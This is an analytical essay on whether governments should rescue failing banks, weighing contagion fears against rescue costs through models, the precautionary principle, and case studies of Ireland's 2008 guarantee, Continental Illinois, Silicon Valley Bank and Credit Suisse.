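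A trusted regulator can close the bad bank openly. If depositors had been 90 percent sure that the regulator was skilled, they would still be 69 percent sure after the closure. They would expect just under 10 percent of banks to be unsound and would leave their money where it was. At the other extreme, Morrison and White find that when a regulator is very probably incompetent, its banks are not worth preserving. The case for keeping quiet about a bad bank therefore applies to regulators with middling reputations.

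But depositors who expect the regulator to conceal bad news are less willing to put money in banks to begin with. Morrison and White conclude that a regulator with a weak reputation should have little discretion and be required to disclose its lending, while one with a middling reputation may do better with some freedom to act in secret.

Morrison and White think this helps explain events in Britain. Depositors ran on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007 when the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, later received secret loans and suffered no such run. The politician Vince Cable called the secrecy a "shocking cover-up", but Morrison and White defend it as necessary to keep the banking system stable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because by the time of the secret loans, depositors had seen the government guarantee every deposit at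 Northern Rock.

The model justifies secret support better than public rescue. Morrison and White say a public rescue inevitably damages the regulator's reputation. They suggest American officials limited the damage in 2008 by taking stakes in all the big banks, which hid how many needed the money.

Nobody can tell the two models apart just by watching a regulator delay, because in both the regulator knowingly keeps a bad bank open and would officially say that closing it might cause a panic.

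### Evidence from the timing of closures

Comparing bank closures before and after elections can help separate political motives from the danger a failure poses to other banks. A bank is no more likely to bring down others in the month before an election than in the month after, but its failure is more embarrassing to the politicians in charge. If only the danger mattered, officials should close banks as often before elections as after them.

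Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç tested this in 2005 with the largest banks in 21 emerging markets between 1994 and 2000. They found that banks were much less likely to fail before elections. But as Liu and Ngo note, the sample had only 164 banks, of which 40 failed, and corruption is probably a bigger problem in those countries than in rich democracies.

Liu and Ngo studied bank failures in the United States, where the law fixes the dates of elections for governor and the states don't all vote in the same year. They collected all 3,995 bank failures from 1934 to 2012 and used the 1,966 with suitable accounts for their main analysis. They estimated that a bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor.

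A simple count shows almost no difference, with 941 failures in the 12 months before an election and 963 in the 12 months after. More than two thirds of the failures happened during the crises of 1986–1992 and 2007–2010, so Liu and Ngo's result depends heavily on how well they adjusted for those crises.

Liu and Ngo also found that the whole effect came from states where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature. Close elections, when politicians have most to lose from a scandal, made no significant difference. They suggest that competition makes delay riskier for politicians as well as more tempting. Still, these results suggest that the power to interfere matters at least as much as the fear of blame.

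*The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 700 bank failures around four presidential elections. Failures were again less likely in the year before a vote. If blame avoidance explained this dip, we would expect it to be largest for the banks whose failure would have been most politically damaging, but it was no larger for them. Fungáčová and colleagues call their evidence mixed.

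Regulators' preferences are harder to observe than election dates. In *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015) inferred them from American regulators' decisions. A regulator can close a troubled bank now or keep it open and decide again later, but waiting may raise the eventual bill for the deposit insurance fund. If regulators keep waiting when closure would be cheaper for the fund, they must be reluctant to close the bank for some other reason. Kang and colleagues used a method from labour economics to estimate how strong that reluctance was.

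For 1986–1992, they found that regulators put off costs, responded to political influence and were reluctant to close the largest and the smallest troubled banks. Fear of contagion would explain the reluctance about the largest banks, but it hardly explains the reluctance about the smallest, because few people think their failure would spread. The method cannot show whether the further harm regulators were avoiding was to society or to themselves.

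These biases were gone in 2008–2012, according to the university's account, *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015). Malcolm Wardlaw credits the change to American regulators' self-examination after the earlier failures. If he is right, procedures can do much to correct a reluctance to close banks.

Most of these studies concern delay, which is only a small part of what officials do when they rescue a large firm. In January 2009, for example, the deposit insurer tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland, but a congressman and the city's mayor intervened and delayed the seizure by 11 months. The bank's failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

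The studies also don't solve the puzzle about omissions. Wardlaw points out that an ordinary company files for bankruptcy but "a bank gets shut down by a regulator". Closing a bank is therefore an act and leaving it open is an omission, so omission bias would make regulators delay closures even if they felt no special duty to prevent a collapse. Rescuing a hedge fund or an insurer, however, requires an act.

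American law required large banks to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure, and Silicon Valley Bank filed one in 2022. When its depositors ran in the spring of 2023, regulators set the plan aside, guaranteed all the deposits and offered support to the whole banking sector. The Swiss authorities also abandoned their prepared plan for Credit Suisse that spring. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, argues that regulators are very unlikely to try an untested tool in a panic, when interested parties are lobbying for a rescue and a mistake could put millions out of work.

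An official who wants to avoid blame would certainly choose a method that has worked before, but so might one who is thinking only of the public. Zhang adds that the prepared plans deal with one firm at a time and cannot reassure depositors everywhere, which is a reason to set them aside in a general panic, regardless of how that affects anyone's career. Zhang proposes using the plans first on somewhat smaller firms, so that regulators gain experience when less is at stake.

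### Who supplies the estimate

Officials who want a reason for a rescue can usually get one from the firm, which knows its own contracts best and has the most to gain. Five weeks after its first loan to AIG, the New York Fed (2008) had a draft memo on what would happen if the insurer failed. The memo stated that much of its information came from AIG's managers and that its conclusions were preliminary. The largest danger was to market confidence, which the memo called "impossible to quantify".

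The memo also explains why officials relied on the firm. AIG had sold contracts that helped European banks meet their capital requirements, and its failure might have left those banks short by $2.4 billion to $11.1 billion. The banks' regulators could have narrowed that range, but asking them might have started a panic, and the New York Fed had held off "to avoid shouting 'Fire!' in a crowded theater".

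The memo included evidence that some risks might be smaller than feared. Other firms had worried about the cost of replacing their contracts with Lehman, but this had no systemic effects. Lehman's book of such contracts was ten times larger than AIG's, so the memo suggested that this risk might be small. It also noted that several of AIG's other exposures had shrunk since September.

AIG (2009) used uncertainty about contagion to argue for more public money in a confidential draft dated 26 February and titled *AIG: Is the Risk Systemic?* The firm warned of a "chain reaction of enormous proportion", conceded that some of the consequences it listed were speculative, and argued from Lehman's example that the effects of such a failure "cannot be foreseen".

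Within days, regulators agreed to provide another $30 billion. PropertyCasualty360 reported that a later draft of the paper was prepared with government input, which suggests that the firm and its rescuers were by then making the case together. The warnings could still have been right, since AIG was large and had contracts with banks all over the world. But officials had no comparable paper from anyone who stood to gain by arguing that the damage would be small.

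The decision to rescue a firm can depend on the estimated cost of a crisis. Fuhrer reports that when the Swiss government supported UBS in 2008, the estimated cost of a systemic crisis was between 60 and 300 percent of Switzerland's annual output, compared with at most 15 percent for the rescue. If those were the only costs, the break-even probability of a crisis would be 25 percent at the lower estimate and 5 percent at the higher one. An official who thought the chance of a crisis was 10 percent would rescue the bank at the higher estimate but not at the lower one.

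### When blame follows danger

Defenders of the rescuers can accept much of this and still think the decisions were right. People blame officials for a collapse because it does harm, so an official who fears blame has a personal reason to prevent that harm. People don't usually object to this kind of self-interest in a pilot, who has a personal reason to land safely. In Morrison and White's model, protecting the regulator's reputation can also protect depositors.

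Recent work on bank closures gives this reply some support. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) find that American supervisors typically close banks based on hard figures for their capital. Supervisors still have some discretion because they influence those figures by making banks recognize losses. Stricter supervision led to faster closures and lower costs for the insurance fund, but it could also reduce lending. A supervisor who delays a closure may therefore be helping borrowers as well as avoiding an awkward announcement.

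Fear of blame is easiest to distinguish from concern about danger when a failing bank survives until after an election or is too small to threaten anyone. In those cases, the evidence for political or personal motives is fairly good. In the largest rescues, the possible damage and the possible blame grow together, so an official moved by either would do much the same thing. Whether LTCM's collapse would have spread did not depend on what William McDonough feared for his own position. His motives matter mainly because outsiders had to rely on his judgement of the danger.

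But the public blames officials for only some of the harm their decisions cause. If they let a firm fail and a cascade follows, the public knows who was responsible. It is harder to blame them when a rescue encourages other firms to take reckless risks, because the losses may come years later, at firms with no visible link to the original decision, after the officials have moved on.

Voters could correct this if they punished governments for expensive rescues. In 2007, Philip Keefer found some sign that they do, reporting that banking crises cost taxpayers less in countries with more competitive elections. Gandrud and Hallerberg, in *When all is said and done*, repeated the analysis with a larger, corrected dataset and found no such link.

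## The case that precaution also counts against rescue

A rescue can also end badly. In the worked example a rescue always cost 10 units, and the argument from unlimited damage only works if that cost is limited. But a rescue may leave the state with far larger debts than officials expected, or encourage other firms to take risks that end in a bigger failure. Officials who consider the worst outcome of a failure should also consider the worst outcome of a rescue, and caution may then favour neither rescuing the firm nor letting it fail.

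### The precautionary principle and its narrower versions

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Under its mild versions, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the strong version also covers lesser threats and reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something risky must show that it is safe.

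The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance. He writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". A regulator who bans a new drug for fear of side effects leaves some patients untreated, so the ban also puts health at risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some danger.

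A finance minister who applied the strong version of the precautionary principle to a failing bank would be stuck in the same way, because letting the bank fail might start a cascade of failures and rescuing it might ruin the public finances. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They may notice the crowd outside a failing bank and overlook the reckless loans that a rescue could encourage elsewhere.

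Sunstein still supported precaution in some cases. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he kept it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials also consider the costs and new dangers of the precautions. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he added that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible loss while waiting for better information. But he pointed out that precautions can be irreversible too, for instance when the money spent on them can't be recovered.

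In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on John Rawls's conditions for when maximin is a reasonable rule. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the outcome the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters.

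A rescue meets these conditions only if it guarantees an acceptable outcome. Suppose the rescue in the worked example still costs 10 units at first but may lead to a further loss of 300, perhaps because the firm turns out to owe far more than it owns.

| | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 10 | 310 |
| Let it fail | 2 | 200 |

Maximin now favours letting the firm fail. Minimax regret does too, because the largest possible regret is 308 after a rescue and 190 after a failure. Officials willing to use probabilities get a less drastic result. If the further loss has a 5 percent chance, the expected cost of a rescue rises from 10 to 25, and the break-even probability of spread rises from about 4 to about 12 percent.

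### When neither loss has a limit

Maximin can't rank two options if the losses from both are unbounded, because neither has a worst case to compare. This is true even when one option is plainly better. Suppose that in every possible state of the world, letting the firm fail would cause a loss 10 units larger than rescuing it would, but neither loss has an upper limit. Anyone would choose the rescue, but maximin gives no reason to prefer it.

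Minimax regret would handle that example correctly, but it cannot rank the options if each might turn out worse than the other by any amount. Officials could then ask which option is more likely to cause very large losses, but that requires some idea of the probabilities, which maximin was supposed to do without.

The economist Martin Weitzman studied expected losses of this kind in a 2009 paper on climate change. A distribution of losses has a fat tail if the probability falls slowly as the losses grow. Weitzman showed that people with limited data on how widely outcomes vary should expect a fat tail. Under common assumptions about how badly people need their last bit of income, the expected harm is then infinite.

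Suppose every loss is at least 1 unit, and a loss 100 times as large is only 10 times as rare. The chance of losing more than 100 is then 10 percent, and the chance of losing more than 10,000 is 1 percent. If officials count every loss above 100 as 100, the expected loss is 19. If they raise that cap to 10,000, it is 199, and with a cap of a million it is 1,999. The estimate depends almost entirely on where they put the cap, and they have no data on losses that large.

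Weitzman's result is a good reason not to ignore a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely, but it doesn't show that a particular precaution is worth any price. A fat-tailed distribution can have a finite average, and the economist William Nordhaus objected that an infinite expected loss requires both a very fat tail and special assumptions about how people value avoiding extreme poverty. A country also can't lose more than it has. And if a rescue has the same kind of tail as a failure, both expected losses are infinite and comparing them is again useless.

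Officials may avoid this problem through one-sided pessimism, using the worst case for one option and the best guess for the other. In the example, a supporter of rescue might compare a failure that costs 200 with a rescue that costs 10. An opponent could just as easily compare a rescue that costs 310 with a failure that costs 2.

### Ireland's guarantee

On the night of 29 September 2008, the Irish government decided to guarantee most of the debts of the Irish-owned banks. These banks had lent heavily against property during a long boom, often using short-term loans that they had to renew every few weeks or months. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in mid-September, lenders became much less willing to renew those loans. Anglo Irish Bank, which specialised in lending to property developers and had grown twenty-fold in a decade, was in the most immediate trouble.

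*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), a report to the finance minister, reconstructed the decision. Patrick Honohan had become governor of the central bank a year after the guarantee. On Sunday 28 September, officials thought Anglo could last the week. On Monday its shares closed at €2.30, down from €4.28 on Friday, and it became clear that the bank could not survive another day. The heads of the two largest banks, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks, asked to see the prime minister and the finance minister that evening and urged them to guarantee the banks' debts and nationalise Anglo.

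Officials had already formally noted a guarantee as an option in January, February and June 2008, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report*, which covers a later parliamentary inquiry. But Honohan and colleagues found no documents setting out the advantages, drawbacks and likely costs of the alternatives.

Officials believed that the banks were short of cash but solvent, meaning that their assets would eventually cover their debts. The regulator had told them so, and the consultants who examined Anglo did not expect it to become insolvent. Nyberg's *Misjudging Risk*, the 2011 report of an official commission, adds that the banks still met all regulatory ratios. But officials knew that investors were worried about the banks' property loans and gave those worries little weight.

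They had already agreed that no Irish bank should fail. Honohan and colleagues note that this went against the textbook view that only systemically important banks deserve protection. Anglo had branches in six Irish cities and was not central to the payments system. But the other banks had similar property loans and depended on the same kind of short-term funding, so their lenders would have taken Anglo's failure as a warning. Honohan and colleagues think the main banks would probably have run out of cash within days and been unable to honour cheques and other payments. They believe the damage would have reached tens of billions of euros.

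Events abroad made officials even less willing to let a bank fail. European policymakers saw the American decision not to save Lehman as a mistake. Nyberg understood that the European Central Bank had advised Ireland not to let any bank fail, and Europe had no joint plan to help.

The two-year guarantee covered all deposits, including those of companies and other banks, as well as most of the banks' bonds. It even covered dated subordinated debt, bonds with a fixed repayment date whose holders had agreed to take losses before other lenders. Merrill Lynch, which was advising the finance ministry, had expected the guarantee to exclude these bonds. Honohan and colleagues could find no other government that guaranteed such debt during the crisis.

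Honohan and colleagues put the total at €365 billion, almost two and a half times Ireland's annual gross national product (GNP). Nyberg put it at €375 billion, with customers' deposits making up less than half. Officials thought a large payout was unlikely and did not try to estimate one. A 10 percent loss on €365 billion would have been €36.5 billion, about a quarter of annual GNP. Honohan and colleagues thought a banking collapse would cause damage of the same order of magnitude.

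Officials compared the worst case if Anglo failed, the collapse of the whole banking system, with only their best guess of what the guarantee would cost. This is a better criticism of how much they guaranteed than of their decision to act. If Honohan and colleagues are right, the worst case was also the likely result of letting Anglo fail without protecting the other banks. But many of the long-term bondholders could not have demanded their money that week, so guaranteeing their bonds did little to stop the run.

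### What the guarantee cost

The banks' losses turned out to be large. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General reports in *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures* that the State put €66.8 billion into the banks. After recoveries and borrowing costs, the estimated net cost was €45.7 billion by the end of 2021, or about 30 percent of Ireland's annual GNP at the time of the guarantee. Anglo and a smaller lender, Irish Nationwide, accounted for €37.3 billion of that net cost. *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises* (2017) gives a higher figure for the cost of intervention, more than 40 percent of GDP, probably because it leaves out later recoveries.

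McAleer (2026), in *Will PTSB sale leave taxpayers in profit after bailing out the banks?*, reports that once the State completes the sale of its last stake, it will have recovered €30.7 billion from three of the surviving banks, having put in €29.3 billion. It is still about €30 billion down on Anglo and Irish Nationwide. These figures compare cash paid with cash received and exclude the full cost of the State's borrowing.

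The State would not have saved all this money by refusing the guarantee, because the banks had made the bad loans years before. Whelan (2025), in *Reflections on the Irish Banking Crisis*, calls the poor supervision that allowed those loans the biggest economic policy mistake in Irish history. Honohan and colleagues conclude that most of the damage was unavoidable by September 2008. But the guarantee affected who paid, probably by moving some of the losses from bondholders to taxpayers.

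Ireland's guarantee also had knock-on effects abroad. Honohan and colleagues report that it put pressure on the funding of British banks, which competed with Irish banks for deposits, and on other governments to offer similar guarantees. Within ten days Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Slovakia and Slovenia had introduced blanket guarantees of deposits, though none was as broad as Ireland's.

Both official reports criticize the guarantee without rejecting it outright. Honohan and colleagues conclude that the government needed an extensive guarantee but made it too broad. They say that, with hindsight, it might have been cheaper to guarantee every bank except Anglo and let Anglo close. Closing Anglo would have carried its own risks, including anger abroad at a second Lehman, and officials had no idea how large Anglo's losses would be.

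Nyberg describes the guarantee as the "least bad" option given what officials believed, but says they did not properly assess the long-term risk. The Journal reports that he told the parliamentary inquiry the government had taken the "safe option". It was safe in that it gave the banks the best chance of opening the next morning.

Both reports also suggest that emergency loans from the central bank could have given officials a few days to consult other governments and prepare to nationalise Anglo at the weekend. Nyberg warns that delay carried serious risks, because a series of measures that looked inadequate could have destroyed what confidence remained.

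A few days would probably not have revealed the size of the losses. In May 2010, 20 months after the guarantee, Honohan and colleagues expected the State to write off about €25 billion of the capital it put into Anglo and Irish Nationwide, and the two lenders eventually needed almost €35 billion. But a short loan would have left the State more choices. The guarantee bound it for two years and made it harder to impose losses on bondholders. This weakens the argument that a rescue is easier to reverse than a failure.

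### A model in which uncertainty favours failure

Uncertainty can also be a reason not to rescue the first failing firm. *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) starts from a familiar problem. A government may promise never to rescue banks, but it will usually break that promise if several get into trouble at once, to avoid something worse. The banks know this, so they take more risk and set aside less cash.

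The paper's simple version has two banks, each with a project that may need more cash to finish. If only one bank is short of cash, the other can take over its project. If both are short, only the government can help. The government sees that the first bank is short but doesn't know whether the second is too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished project is worth 3 units and needs 1 more unit of cash. Cash from the other bank costs society 1, so a takeover gains 2. Public cash costs society 2.5 because raising taxes does damage, so a public rescue gains only 0.5. The government also can't aim its support at one bank, so if it rescues the first while the second is healthy, the second takes public cash it doesn't need, at a loss of 1.5.

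| Net gain to society | Both banks in trouble | Only one in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue the first bank at once | 1 | −1 |
| Wait for a second bank to get into trouble | 0.5 | 2 |

Waiting is better unless the chance that both banks are in trouble is above about 86 percent. If the government waits and the second bank gets into trouble, it rescues that bank and has lost only the first project.

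This changes how the banks behave beforehand. Each wants slightly more cash than its rival so that it won't be the first to get into trouble, and both keep adding cash until they have enough to finish their projects unaided. Nosal and Ordoñez call this strategic restraint. The government gets the result it would have got from a binding promise never to rescue anyone, even though it can't make such a promise.

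The result is sensitive to the cost of public money. If it costs 1.1 units instead of 2.5, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance that both banks are in trouble is below about 10 percent. The model also assumes that the government can't cheaply keep the first bank open while it learns more. If it could, a week of support might be better than letting the bank fail.

If one bank is too large for the others to take over, the government is more likely to rescue it even when it is the first to get into trouble. The large bank then has little reason to be careful, and smaller banks need only be slightly safer than it is. In the paper's basic version, strategic restraint also disappears if banks insure each other against their individual losses, because the government can then infer from the timing of a failure whether the trouble is general. Some restraint can remain if the insurance is limited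 and chance also affects which bank gets into trouble first.

The most important assumption for contagion uncertainty is that the first bank's failure doesn't cause the second. The government doesn't know whether one bank or both have suffered a shock, but under this assumption, waiting can't cause a second failure. In Ireland, however, waiting for a second failure could have meant losing most of the banking system within days. Nosal and Ordoñez suggest that American officials let Lehman fail partly because they were unsure what kind of trouble they faced and hoped the financial system would recover without costly intervention. Whether such a gamble is reasonable depends on how far the first failure is likely to spread.

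### The rescuers' reply

Defenders of rescue can reply that its harms usually arrive more slowly than those of a collapse. A cascade may do much of its damage within days, but banks that expect help take years to build up reckless loans. In that time, governments can make banks hold more capital, supervise them more strictly or pass laws for closing them safely. Timothy Geithner made a similar argument about inflation in 2008.

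In the example with a possible further loss of 300, a 10 percent chance of that loss raises the expected cost of a rescue to 40 and the break-even probability of spread to about 19 percent. If later regulation cuts that chance to 2 percent, the expected cost falls to 16 and the break-even probability to about 7 percent. The prospect of better rules can therefore justify a rescue that would otherwise not be worthwhile.

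Banks' recent record gives this reply some support. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, find that the global banking system held up well through the pandemic and the inflation that followed. They attribute this partly to the stronger capital and regulation introduced after the 2007–2009 crisis, but also to prompt support from governments and central banks, so the record doesn't show that banks can now do without help. About 90 percent of the deposits the authorities protected at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 were above the insured limit, so large depositors at other banks may now expect the same treatment.

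Later policy also recovered some of Ireland's losses. The government created an agency, NAMA, to buy bad property loans from the banks and sell them gradually. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Special Report 120*, at the end of 2025 NAMA expected to finish with a surplus of €5.15 billion.

But the costs of the Irish rescue came quickly. By the end of 2010 the State had put €46.8 billion into the banks. According to *Ireland's Financial Crisis*, Ireland had to apply for outside financial help that November, as worries about European government debt grew. That was only 26 months after the guarantee. Better regulation could make the next crisis less likely, but it couldn't undo the loans Irish banks had already made or release the State from its promise to their creditors.

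The rescuers' reply is therefore more convincing about moral hazard than about debts the state takes on immediately. Even for moral hazard, it depends on officials imposing stricter rules after a rescue. They may have little reason to do so once the panic has passed, because banks will resist and few voters will thank them for preventing a crisis.

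## How far failures have spread compared with what was feared

A rescue is worth its dangers only if the failure would have been worse. In three well-documented rescues, officials described what they feared, and later evidence gives some idea of whether they were right. The evidence is best for Continental Illinois in 1984, where officials put numbers on the danger. It is weaker for Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, which collapsed in March 2023.

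### Continental Illinois

Continental was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. It had grown quickly by lending to businesses, including oil and gas producers, and had bought about $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Many of Penn Square's loans were nearly worthless. Illinois law stopped banks from opening branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers and borrowed most of its money from other banks, companies and foreign investors, often for very short periods.

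In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy started a run on Continental Illinois. The bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. On 17 May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, put in $1.5 billion and a group of banks added $500 million. The FDIC also promised that no depositor or general creditor would lose anything. In July it took over billions of dollars of bad loans and an 80 percent stake in the parent company.

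Officials defended the rescue largely by pointing to the risk to other banks. Many small banks cleared their cheques through Continental and kept money there. In *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank*, the FDIC's chairman, William Isaac (1984), told Congress that almost 2,300 small banks had nearly $6 billion at risk. Of these, 66 had more at risk than their entire capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Another 113 had between half and all of their capital at risk.

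C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised Continental, used these exposures to estimate how many banks would have failed if Continental had collapsed. He testified that the 66 banks would certainly have failed, along with a good number of the 113, for a total of about a hundred.

The figures appear in an FDIC memo of 19 June 1984, a month after the agency decided on the rescue. According to *Continental Illinois National Bank*, a 1985 staff report by the House Banking Committee, the memo compared the money each bank had at Continental with that bank's capital. It did not subtract the $100,000 that the FDIC insured for each depositor, or what creditors would have recovered from the sale of Continental's assets. Isaac told the committee that the FDIC had never predicted how many banks would fail. He had seen "very rough" numbers in May, but he admitted that there were no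 written analyses and called the estimates "educated guesses".

A bank can have more than its entire capital at risk and still survive, because it will usually get some of the money back. If creditors lose a share *L* of each dollar, a bank becomes insolvent only if its exposure is more than 1/*L* times its capital. For example, a bank with $1 million of capital and $1.5 million at Continental would be one of the 66 banks whose exposure exceeded their capital. If Continental's creditors lost 60 cents on the dollar, that bank would lose $900,000 and have $100,000 of capital left.

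The committee's staff estimated how many banks would have failed at different loss rates. *What Is Systemic Risk*, an article sceptical of contagion, reports the results (Kaufman and Scott, 2003). The table compares them with the FDIC's count, which in effect assumes that creditors would have lost everything.

| Loss on each dollar | Exposure needed to wipe out a bank's capital, ignoring insurance | Banks made insolvent | Other banks losing at least half their capital |
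|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cents (FDIC memo) | 100% of capital | 66 | 113 |
| 60 cents (House staff) | 167% of capital | 27 | 56 |
| 10 cents (House staff) | 1,000% of capital | 0 | 2 |

The two often-cited figures, 66 and 27, are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how much creditors would have recovered.

The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, or 3.27 percent of Continental's assets, according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. If creditors had lost that same share of their money, a bank would have become insolvent only if Continental owed it more than 30 times its capital.

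But the FDIC's loss came from a bank that stayed open, and a hurried liquidation would probably have recovered less. Isaac thought the small banks would have lost more than $1 billion, which is at least 17 cents of each dollar they had at risk. The worst of the other large failures the FDIC lists for comparison cost about 23 percent of the bank's assets. Even at that rate, a bank would have become insolvent only if it had more than four times its capital at Continental. Conover's figure of a hundred failures therefore looks far too high as an estimate of the damage from direct losses.

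The staff's calculation leaves out the harm from frozen deposits. Isaac said depositors and other creditors with over $30 billion in claims would have waited years for their money. The FDIC would have needed a month or more to pay even Continental's insured depositors. Suppose a small bank has $1 million of capital and $900,000 at Continental, and eventually gets back 97 percent of its deposit. The bank stays solvent throughout, so the staff's method would count it as safe. But if its own customers want to withdraw $900,000 while the deposit is frozen, it may have to close.

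The calculation also leaves out panic. Regulators feared that lenders would next desert First Chicago, Manufacturers Hanover or Bank of America, all of which looked vulnerable. A week after the rescue, Manufacturers Hanover's share price fell 11 percent in a day because of rumours about its funding, and the shares of other large banks fell too, even though Continental's creditors were safe. The Congressional Budget Office thought the long-term effects of a failure could have been enormous, but called them "impossible to measure".

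Several economists have since looked for signs of contagion in other banks' share prices. Federal Reserve History describes the evidence as mixed but generally weak. This gives the sceptics some support, although investors may have stayed calm because they expected a rescue. The FDIC had already lent $325 million to save First Pennsylvania, another large bank, in 1980.

Todd and Thomson (1990) quote Isaac himself as wondering in 1989 whether it would have been better to let Continental fail (*An Insider's View of the Political Economy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper). Many of the large banks he had worried about had failed anyway, and he thought the delay had probably made their failures more expensive for the FDIC.

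If he was right, the rescue postponed some failures without preventing them. Delay has some value because regulators can deal with one large failure more easily than with several in the same week. In 1987 Congress also gave the FDIC the power to run a failed bank temporarily, which it had lacked when Continental got into trouble. The 1984 forecast included neither the benefit of delay nor this new power.

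### Silicon Valley Bank

In 1991 Congress tried to make such rescues rarer. The FDIC must now deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so depositors often lose some of their money above the insured limit. The law makes an exception when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and protecting more creditors would reduce that harm. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. Other banks later pay for any loss through a special charge.

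The exception requires officials to forecast contagion, but the law does not specify how likely the harm has to be. Officials with the same evidence could therefore reach different decisions.

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on Friday, when regulators closed the bank. By Sunday evening they had also closed Signature Bank in New York, and the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had approved the exception for both.

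Officials had better evidence of contagion than their predecessors had in 1984, because other banks were already losing deposits. The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, told Congress later that month that several banks with large uninsured deposits had reported withdrawals and some had borrowed to meet them. Officials can tell from such reports that a run has begun, but not how many banks will fail because of it.

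The law also requires a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO. In a preliminary report that April, the GAO blamed the two failures on risky strategies and poor risk management, and criticized supervisors for not acting firmly enough on problems they had found. These findings help explain why the two banks failed, but they provide little evidence about what would have happened to other banks if uninsured depositors had lost money.

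In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner later used payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. That was many more than failed, but fewer than saw their share prices fall sharply. Large depositors drove the runs. Banks with weak finances were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not, and those that did were disproportionately listed on the stock market. This suggests that depositors reacted partly to real weaknesses and partly to what they expected other depositors to do.

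Those 22 runs took place in a crisis in which the government stepped in within days, so we can't infer from them how many there would have been if Silicon Valley Bank's customers had lost money. Erica Jiang and colleagues calculated that if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew their money, almost 190 American banks would not have enough left to repay their insured depositors. Like the FDIC's figure of 66 banks, this estimate measures vulnerability. It would be a forecast only if there were good reason to expect half of those depositors to leave.

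The rescue did not stop every run. First Republic, a Californian bank with many wealthy customers, lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter of 2023. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there to restore confidence, but regulators still closed it on 1 May. The number of failures after the rescue doesn't show whether the guarantee prevented others. A defender could argue that more banks would have failed without it, and a critic that the remaining banks would have survived anyway.

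The FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature cost about $16.3 billion. It later charged that sum to other banks, mostly large ones.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had lost its customers' trust after years of scandals and losses, and wealthy clients began to withdraw large sums in October 2022. The American bank failures made matters worse. In mid-March 2023 the Swiss central bank offered to lend it up to 50 billion francs, but the withdrawals continued.

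The authorities had prepared a bail-in that would have wiped out the shareholders and converted tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into new shares. The former bondholders would then have owned a bank with fresh capital, which could have stayed open while new managers shrank it. The central bank would probably still have had to lend it a lot of money, because new capital does not by itself stop depositors from leaving.

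On Sunday 19 March the government announced instead that UBS would take over Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs, with public guarantees. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. No country had used a bail-in on one of the world's largest banks, and investors were already nervous.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the case that October. It concluded that the plan had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the takeover, but it found problems that needed attention, including the legal difficulty of converting bonds held by American investors into shares. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed the collapse mainly on Credit Suisse's managers and credited the authorities with averting a global financial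 crisis.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Stability Board considered whether the authorities could have carried out the plan, which depends on laws, contracts and preparation. The inquiry's conclusion depends on how investors would have reacted on Monday morning. A bail-in could have been legally sound and still frightened the bondholders of other banks.

UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse also frightened some investors. The Swiss regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, although shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received something from UBS. On Monday, similar bonds issued by other European banks fell sharply, until regulators in the European Union and Britain said they would make shareholders bear losses first.

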